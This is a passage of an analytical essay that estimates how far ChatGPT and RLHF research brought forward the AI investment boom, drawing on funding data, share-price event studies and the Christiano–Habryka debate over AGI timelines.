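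AI's share of venture capital can also mislead, because total start-up funding was shrinking. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice of a shrinking startup funding* (2023) reports that AI companies received a quarter of American venture capital that year, more than double their share the year before. Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns shares in a start-up, found an even sharper change among its customers. AI companies received 10% of the money in Series A rounds, usually a start-up's first large investment, in the last quarter of 2022 and 27% in the first quarter of 2023.

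Most of that change came from a drop in funding for other companies. AI companies on Carta raised $754 million in the first quarter, 58% more than in the previous one, while other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, 54% less. If the others had raised as much as before, AI's share would have been only about 14%, so perhaps 4 of the 17 percentage points came from more money for AI. But venture investors were cutting back almost everywhere, and without ChatGPT they might have cut back on AI as well. In that case, the 58% increase understates ChatGPT's effect.

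ChatGPT may even have reduced some investment by making it cheaper to start a company. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, venture firms with many holdings in the industries most affected by generative AI made about 8% more investments after ChatGPT's release, but their first rounds were about 12% smaller. Together, these changes imply roughly 5% less money in first rounds.

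### Share prices around the launch

Share prices respond to news within days, so an event study can cover a much shorter period than a comparison of yearly funding. Researchers choose a window around an announcement and compare the returns on shares the announcement should affect with the returns on other shares. If nothing else in the window affected the two groups differently, the announcement explains the difference in returns.

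In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) applied this method to ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 judge, for each of 19,265 tasks that make up American occupations, whether a tool like ChatGPT could cut the time needed by at least half. They averaged the scores across the tasks in each occupation, then across the occupations in each company, to estimate how much of a company's work such tools could speed up. Office-based companies scored high, while restaurants, shops and haulage firms scored low.

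They then sorted companies into five groups by this score and compared the highest group with the lowest. For each day $t$, the abnormal return of a group is

$$AR_t = R_t - \beta R_{m,t}$$

where $R_t$ is the group's return, $R_{m,t}$ is the return of the whole stock market, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the group normally moves with the market. If the market rises 0.5% on a day when a group with a $\beta$ of 1.2 rises 1%, the abnormal return is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4%.

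In a 2024 version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues report that the highest group beat the lowest by 0.44% a day from 30 November to 14 December 2022, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days. They found no significant gap just before or just after those two weeks, and the gain didn't reverse in the following months. The result was similar when they left out technology companies or compared companies only within the same industry.

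Other important news came out during those two weeks. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chairman of the Federal Reserve indicated that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the American stock market rose about 3%. New inflation figures and another interest-rate decision followed at the end of the period. Such news affects some types of company more than others. Eisfeldt and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for five standard characteristics of shares, such as company size, which reduced the gap from 0.44% to 0.35% a day. So a fifth of the original estimate may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and the rest could still include some effect from interest rates.

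Two economists who discussed the paper at conferences raised other problems. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, pointed out that a measure based on time saved tends to pick out tasks that ChatGPT can take over from people, so part of the paper's explanation, that companies gained because they could replace workers, may be built into the measure. Whelan (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, wanted the researchers to study more events, and asked whether investors expected higher profits or had only become willing to accept lower returns. These objections don't eliminate the gap in share prices, but they make it harder to say what caused it.

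The study's greater limitation as evidence about the AI boom is that it compares companies that might use AI with companies that have less use for it, and doesn't estimate how much money went into AI. The 5% gap between the two groups is also compatible with any effect on the market as a whole, because one group could have risen or the other fallen. The study does show that investors took generative AI seriously as a business tool within two weeks of the launch, long before ChatGPT had any revenue. That belief would have made it easier to raise money for AI.

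Raw share prices are a much poorer guide. UCLA Anderson Review's *They’re Calling It the AI Bull Market* notes that Nvidia's shares had risen 150% since ChatGPT's release and Meta's 142%. But in 2022 Nvidia's had lost about half their value and Meta's nearly two-thirds, so some of the rise was a recovery.

### Later event studies

Dessaint suggested using a country without ChatGPT for comparison. Italy was one for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after its data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those with low exposure. Shares in Expert.AI, a Milan-listed company that had recently launched a product using GPT, fell about 8% on the day the ban was announced.

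This supports the American result, because both the event and the share price movement were reversed. But the effect is suspiciously large, since losing one chatbot for a month could hardly cost a typical company 9% of its value, especially with Bing still available. Investors probably feared a longer ban or stricter rules in general. Italy also has few listed companies, so a handful of them can shift the average.

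Other researchers found weaker effects. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) cites one study in which share prices hardly responded when companies mentioned ChatGPT in official filings, and another in which only companies that had invested heavily in AI gained significantly.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers a later period, from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 language models, and ranks companies by how much their shares tended to rise when AI use grew faster. In the five days around the release of a leading model, shares in the highest-ranked companies outperformed those in the lowest-ranked by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for standard characteristics, though the 0.9% difference is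 only weakly significant. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and an unusually large number of its customers are programmers, so its records may not represent AI use in general.

Their results suggest that investors also respond to other companies' models, and that most of the gains don't depend on releases. Over the whole period, the companies most exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week, and by 0.34% a week excluding weeks with major releases.

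Björkegren's study of bonds shows how much such results can depend on the choice of events. Earlier research had found that interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of new AI models, nearly all of them closed models that users couldn't download. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Investors have no obvious reason to draw opposite conclusions from such similar technology, and Björkegren allows that the release dates may simply have coincided with other movements in the market. That problem is worse for a single release, so market movements around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't settle much by themselves.

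### What else drove the spending

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and was much better at exams, programming and reasoning. Most of the large funding rounds of 2023 came after it, so investors had seen both. Companies whose workforces were most exposed to AI also had another period of unusually high returns in early March. Eisfeldt and colleagues connect these returns with GPT-4, but couldn't test the connection in the same way because people already knew the model was coming.

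Programming tools became a large business. GitHub Copilot was on sale before ChatGPT, and Anthropic, whose models are especially popular with programmers, increased its annualised revenue from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $65 billion in July 2026. Borri and colleagues found that programming, technology and science dominate the use of AI through OpenRouter. The product also became very different from the chat page of 2022, as requests in which a model uses outside tools, for example to run code or search files, grew from almost nothing in early 2024 to about half of all text processed on OpenRouter by April 2026.

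Reasoning models further increased the demand for chips. They write out long chains of working before they answer, so each answer takes far more computing than ChatGPT's did in 2022. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so this part of the boom depended much less on human feedback.

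According to Stanford HAI, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Total spending on AI still rose, as lower prices made many new uses worthwhile.

Governments also contributed to the boom, in some cases before ChatGPT was released. The United States passed a law subsidising chip factories in August 2022 and restricted exports of advanced chips to China that October. Chinese companies then stockpiled the chips that were still legal. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres. A tax law passed that July let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

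### Why ChatGPT's share shrinks

A year after ChatGPT's launch, most of the extra investment in AI could plausibly be attributed to it. The $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 is much harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because by then they had years of sales figures to go by and were reacting to newer products. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red because of Google's Gemini 3. Goldman reports that he postponed other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

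But the share doesn't shrink automatically. Suppose ChatGPT made the whole boom happen $\Delta$ years earlier, and that spending grows at a yearly rate $g$. The share of this year's spending that wouldn't yet have happened without ChatGPT is

$$1-(1+g)^{-\Delta}$$

The four companies planned to increase their spending by 77% in 2026. At that growth rate, a pull-forward of four months would account for 1 − 1.77^(−1/3), or 17%, of the year's spending, which is about $126 billion. The share falls to 6% if growth slows to 20% a year, and to about 5% if growth stays at 77% but the pull-forward is only one month.

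Growth had not slowed by 2026, so the share due to ChatGPT falls only if a world without it would have been catching up, which it probably would have been. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, and the pace of research on reasoning models and of building chip factories and power stations depends only partly on enthusiasm. Companies that start late can also avoid their predecessors' mistakes. But the money raised in 2023 paid for the chips and researchers behind the models of 2024, whose revenue then attracted more money, so some of the head start may have lasted.

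### What else could have set it off

Several other companies had chatbots that might have astonished the public in 2023. The last column is a rough guess.

| Candidate | Situation in November 2022 | What happened | Plausible date without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI chatbot based on GPT-4 | Model trained, consumer product planned | Added to ChatGPT in March 2023 | March to June 2023 |
| Microsoft's new Bing | Microsoft had seen the model | Launched in February 2023 | First half of 2023 |
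| A Google chatbot | LaMDA in limited tests | Bard opened in March 2023 | Mid-2023 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Working assistant, closed to the public | Released in March 2023 | During 2023 |
| DeepMind's Sparrow | Described in a paper | Never released | Late 2023, if at all |

The GPT-4 chatbot is the most likely of these, since some of OpenAI's staff had wanted to wait for GPT-4. A better model would presumably have impressed people at least as much. But OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a short demonstration of an older model, and might have offered its best one only to paying customers or through the API, where GPT-3.5 had attracted little attention.

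As a search engine, Bing would have threatened Google even more directly than ChatGPT did. But Microsoft might have been more careful if no other company had shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. If ChatGPT had never been released, Microsoft might have withdrawn Bing's chatbot after it declared its love to a journalist, just as it had withdrawn Tay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the GPT-4 chatbot had a 60% chance of setting off a similar reaction by the end of June 2023, Bing 40% and Google's chatbot 30%. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 83%. The true chance is probably lower because they weren't independent. Bing and the GPT-4 chatbot used the same company's model, and Google and Anthropic were both reluctant to go first. If nobody had wanted to take the risk, they could all have waited.

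A delay of four to eight months therefore seems most likely, with a small chance of more than a year. It would have mattered least to Microsoft, which was already committed, and to Google and Meta, which could pay for AI out of their profits. It would have mattered more to start-ups. Silicon Valley Bank, which many of them used, failed on 10 March 2023. Without ChatGPT, they would have had to raise money that spring from investors with much less reason to make an exception for AI.

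## Estimates of how far RLHF brought the boom forward

Even if ChatGPT started the boom four to eight months early, RLHF might account for only a few weeks of that, because a chatbot with supervised training alone might have done nearly as well. Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the effect in January 2023, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Both said they were guessing, but they showed enough of their arithmetic for others to check it.

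### What they disagreed about

Christiano wrote the post to defend his work on RLHF against people who thought it had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more profitable. He called the issue "mostly second order for the current bottom line", since companies could get most of the benefit from imitation and quick fixes. He also argued that because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, their accidental contributions to AI's abilities should be a small part of total progress, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise.

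Habryka thought ChatGPT was such a case. He guessed that it was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He wrote that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano had replied that if this were true, more people who cared about capabilities would already be working on RLHF. That reply looks weak in hindsight, because companies can evidently overlook something profitable. Google had a chatbot but, by Jeff Dean's account, didn't appreciate what people would use it for.

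Habryka thought the main disagreement was probably over Christiano's claim that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He thought developers could use RLHF to train for almost any behavior, including avoiding controversial remarks, and that writing good examples of all this would have been "a much greater pain". Christiano replied that written examples give developers finer control but that supervised training works less well. He blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on their base models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

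Later experiments support each of them on one point. LIMA became a decent assistant after training on only 1,000 examples, so writing the examples need not have been so laborious. But it often failed on malicious prompts, where Habryka expected supervised training to struggle.

### Was RLHF nearly the only difference?

Habryka gave RLHF a large share of the credit on the premise that it was "the only substantial difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That premise is wrong because, as commenters pointed out, ChatGPT's base model was GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had also added dialogue training, a chat page and free access. Habryka also wrote that a year and a half passed between the two releases, but the gap was two and a half years. The longer gap strengthens his argument that other companies had had time to set up RLHF and hadn't done it.

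Christiano thought three other differences were much more important. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users as an assistant, it had made ChatGPT far easier to try, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. If ChatGPT was also much more capable, he expected that to be mostly due to unrelated improvements.

In a later comment, Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 had affected total investment much less than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. That may be true of how investors reacted at the time, but OpenAI hadn't told anyone about the new base model, so investors couldn't react to it until they saw what it could do in ChatGPT. Habryka therefore credits ChatGPT with some progress that came from pretraining.

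Two users in the thread reported different experiences with the models. The first had tried text-davinci-002, the FeedME model, in several dialogues and small Turing tests and found it unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was "qualitatively better at dialogue". The second had used OpenAI's API most days for about a year and saw the big improvement in the move from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. That user found the gain from text-davinci-003, the first PPO model in the API, "decidedly less clear". The first user was comparing ChatGPT with a model that had no dialogue training, so the improvement can't all be credited to RLHF. The second user's big improvement came with two changes, FeedME and a different base model.

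Another reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited the hype to a free and convenient chat interface. Its writer guessed that a journalist or investor would have found a chatbot made from imitation and clever prompts "similarly cool". In a separate LessWrong discussion that year, a commenter argued more fully that ChatGPT caused the race between companies because its interface was more intuitive than the Playground's. The commenter said that instruction tuning was an obvious way to make base models commercially useful, that several groups had worked on it at about the same time as OpenAI, and that turning a strong base model into a chatbot didn't require RLHF.

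The last of these points is the strongest, because researchers have built such chatbots. The argument about the interface relies on GPT-3.5's quiet reception in the API, but there the model also lacked dialogue training and a general audience.

Even with the premise corrected, Habryka's estimate that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact could still be right. If ChatGPT needed both RLHF and the chat page, each could account for more than half. But he can no longer reach that figure by ruling out other explanations, and he offered little other evidence for it in January.

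### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much. He also listed other influences on AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and Microsoft's willingness to invest. He argued that if every such factor were credited with an effect as large as Habryka proposed, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain.

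Habryka answered that he meant investment in AI as a whole, much of it inside Google, and he showed how $10 billion could fit:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside existing ones.
2. It could vary by about 50% from year to year, depending on the market and on which products took off.
3. About half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on products.
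4. ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore between 20% and 8% of the part that depended on products.

He found this plausible for what was by far the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40% wouldn't seem totally crazy.

Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Against a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was "probably happy to agree" with that. He then pointed out a flaw in his own objection. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add up, but their effects needn't. With $n$ causes that each have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard deviation of the total is

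$$\sqrt{n s^2} = s\sqrt{n}$$

A hundred causes that each move investment by about $10 billion would give total investment a standard deviation of only $100 billion, because some raise it and others lower it. So ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect even if many other things had effects just as large.

The same correction makes Habryka's fourth step easier to accept. If his range of $50 billion to $125 billion is for a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% (10/125, squared) and 4% (10/50, squared) of the variance, rather than the 8% to 20% he thought he had to defend.

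The two men then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and that an increase lasting only a year would bring it forward by less than a week. Taking everything into account, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

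Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. He thought the $10 billion that ChatGPT attracted would fund work aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI spending, so each dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for further investment ChatGPT might attract and for a small chance that it had made the race between companies much more intense.

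These are guesses about when powerful AI will arrive, and neither man estimated how much earlier the investment boom began. A boom could start six months early and bring AGI forward by only two weeks if most of the early money was wasted or research depended mainly on things other than money.

In February Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after UBS estimated that the chatbot had reached 100 million users in two months. If he meant to raise all his figures, they become $15 billion and 12 to 24 weeks. UBS's figure was probably too high, but even the insiders' figure of 30 million was remarkable growth, so some increase was reasonable.

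### Checking the guesses against 2023

Habryka's guesses were probably too high for total investment and too low for ChatGPT's effect. His $100 billion for new companies was close to Stanford HAI's figure for private AI investment in 2022, about $103 billion. But he also guessed that existing organizations would spend $100 billion to $400 billion on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $148 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, including warehouses and ordinary servers. Even with researchers' salaries added, the upper half of his range is hard to believe.

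Another commenter noticed the problem at the time. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, paid AI staff an average of $300,000, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, they would spend $900,000 per AI employee. Each company would then need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. Nvidia's data-centre sales to all its customers came to $47.5 billion in roughly that year, which suggests the commenter's figure was about right for equipment, though it leaves little for salaries.

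Generative AI start-ups raised $11 billion to $21 billion more in 2023 than the earlier trend would have predicted, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $26 billion above its trend. These amounts overlap, because start-ups spend much of their money on computing, and ChatGPT didn't cause all of either increase. Even so, $10 billion now looks like a modest estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

Christiano was more accurate about OpenAI's valuation. Press reports put it at nearly $20 billion in October 2022 and $29 billion in January 2023, a rise of about $9 billion. Investors may have been paying partly for GPT-4.

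Correcting the amounts brings the two men's estimates closer together. Suppose total AI investment in 2023 was $150 billion, with $100 billion for start-ups and $50 billion for large companies. An increase of $11 billion to $26 billion is then 7% to 17% of that total. Christiano's conversion is 0.4 to 0.5 weeks per percentage point, so ChatGPT would have brought AGI forward by roughly three to nine weeks. That range overlaps the top of Christiano's estimate and the bottom of Habryka's. It is probably too high, because it attributes the whole increase to ChatGPT and assumes that a large increase is as useful per dollar as a small one.

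### Would a delay have lasted?

Christiano also thought RLHF's effect was small because AI would have made up for lost time. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people kept underestimating language models as the models improved, then reacted more abruptly when they discovered how capable the models were. Similarly, he argued that if companies spend less on training now, they have more room to increase spending quickly later. He thought it would be safer to reach transformative AI when training a model cost $10 billion than when it cost $1 billion.

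Christiano gave more numbers in an interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, released on 31 October 2023. Patel suggested that ChatGPT must have brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano didn't dispute this, but he didn't estimate the amount himself. He still thought that GPT-4 might have drawn the same attention if ChatGPT hadn't, and that GPT-4.5 might have if GPT-4 hadn't. Each delay would leave less time between the public noticing AI and the arrival of dangerous AI.

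By then Christiano thought ChatGPT's publicity had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that governments and the public were preparing for AI much faster than before the release, which offset part of the harm. He also guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, half to two-thirds of the year would "get clawed back" later as researchers caught up on the easiest improvements, leaving AI only four to six months behind.

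The same proportions, applied to the 15 weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, would give a lasting delay of five to seven and a half weeks. Christiano's January estimate for ChatGPT was lower, at one to four weeks. The lower figure makes sense because OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT private and continued its research, whereas the year's slowdown he described to Patel would have stopped some of the research.

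The overhang argument works better for ideas than for hardware. Researchers can keep having ideas without public attention, but companies won't build chips that nobody orders. Christiano himself made a similar point when he said that Nvidia probably couldn't keep making more processors during a pause in AI development without demand. Much of the money raised in 2023 was spent on chips, and a later boom would have had to wait for factories to catch up. A commenter on the original post objected instead that people could use the delay to decide against rushing ahead at all.

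Christiano later added a footnote about his own influence because readers had interpreted the post very differently. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during that time and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his personal contribution, which included early work on training language models as well as RLHF, so they aren't an estimate for RLHF as a whole.

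A few days is also a small fraction of the wait he expected. The interview's description lists his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If he thought AGI would more likely than not take at least another 17 years, even a four-week speedup would shorten the wait by less than half a percent.

### More competitors

Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and thought governments would find AI harder to regulate once both companies were committed to it. Christiano suggested that new entrants might matter more than the change in timing. Another commenter was less worried about regulation, since large companies often support rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

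Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba all launched chatbots within five months of ChatGPT, which supports Habryka's view. But all four were already building language models or paying for another company's, so ChatGPT changed what they sold and how fast they moved more than it changed who was working on AI.

A pull-forward estimate can also mislead if extra competition makes investment grow faster as well as start earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI investment would have doubled every year without the extra competitors and grows by 110% a year with them. After one year it is 5% higher than it would have been, which puts it less than four weeks ahead. After three years it is 16% higher and 11 weeks ahead. If Habryka was right about competition, the lead ChatGPT gave AI investment could therefore grow with time, whereas on Christiano's view it should shrink.

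### Multiplying the guesses

Neither man multiplied RLHF's share by the time ChatGPT saved, but their figures make this possible. The share is easiest to interpret as a probability. A 50% share means there was a 50% chance that a supervised ChatGPT would have failed to set off the boom, and the product is an average delay.

| | Christiano's side | Habryka's side |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | 10% (assumed) | 50% (his minimum) |
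| Time by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part of that | 1–3 days | 4–8 weeks |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought the boom forward | 15 weeks (until GPT-4) | 52 weeks (assumed) |
| RLHF's part of that | 1.5 weeks | 26 weeks |

Christiano never put a number on RLHF's share, so the 10% is a guess at what he meant by "very similar". The result is close to the week he mentioned in a footnote, where he said that speeding up a ChatGPT-style awakening by that much was "not a major cost". Habryka never said how long the boom would have taken without ChatGPT. The figure of 52 weeks is based on Christiano's description of their general disagreement. He said Habryka saw events as more random and more dependent on particular decisions.

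The two sides' estimates of how far RLHF brought forward the start of the boom differ by a factor of about 17. Replacing Christiano's 10% for RLHF's share with Habryka's 50% raises Christiano's estimate from 1.5 to 7.5 weeks, while replacing his 15-week delay with 52 weeks raises it only to 5.2. The share makes more difference than the delay, but only because the assumed 10% is so low. With a share of 20%, Christiano's estimate would start at 3 weeks, and the longer delay would raise it to 10.4 weeks, compared with 7.5 for the 50% share.

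It seems most likely that ChatGPT brought the boom forward by four to eight months. If RLHF accounted for 10% of that effect, it brought the boom forward by about 2 to 3.5 weeks, and if it accounted for 50%, by about 9 to 17 weeks. The estimates of RLHF's share vary by a factor of five, while those of ChatGPT's effect vary by a factor of two. Better evidence about chatbots trained with supervised fine-tuning alone would therefore narrow the range more than better evidence about what Google or Microsoft would have done without ChatGPT.

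This calculation removes RLHF from ChatGPT but leaves it available for GPT-4 and later models. To estimate the effect of the early research at OpenAI, we would have to remove RLHF from those models too, until somebody else developed it. We would then replace the estimate of how far ChatGPT brought the boom forward with an estimate of how much later RLHF would have been developed without that research, which could plausibly be anything from zero to 28 months.

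If RLHF would have been ready by November 2022 even without the early research, that research didn't bring the boom forward, whichever share is right. If RLHF would have come nine months late, the average delay to the boom is about four weeks with a share of 10% and four and a half months with a share of 50%. If it would have come 28 months late, the average delays are 12 weeks and 14 months. The 14 months is almost certainly too long, because base models would have kept improving in the meantime and one of them would probably have impressed the public eventually with supervised training alone.
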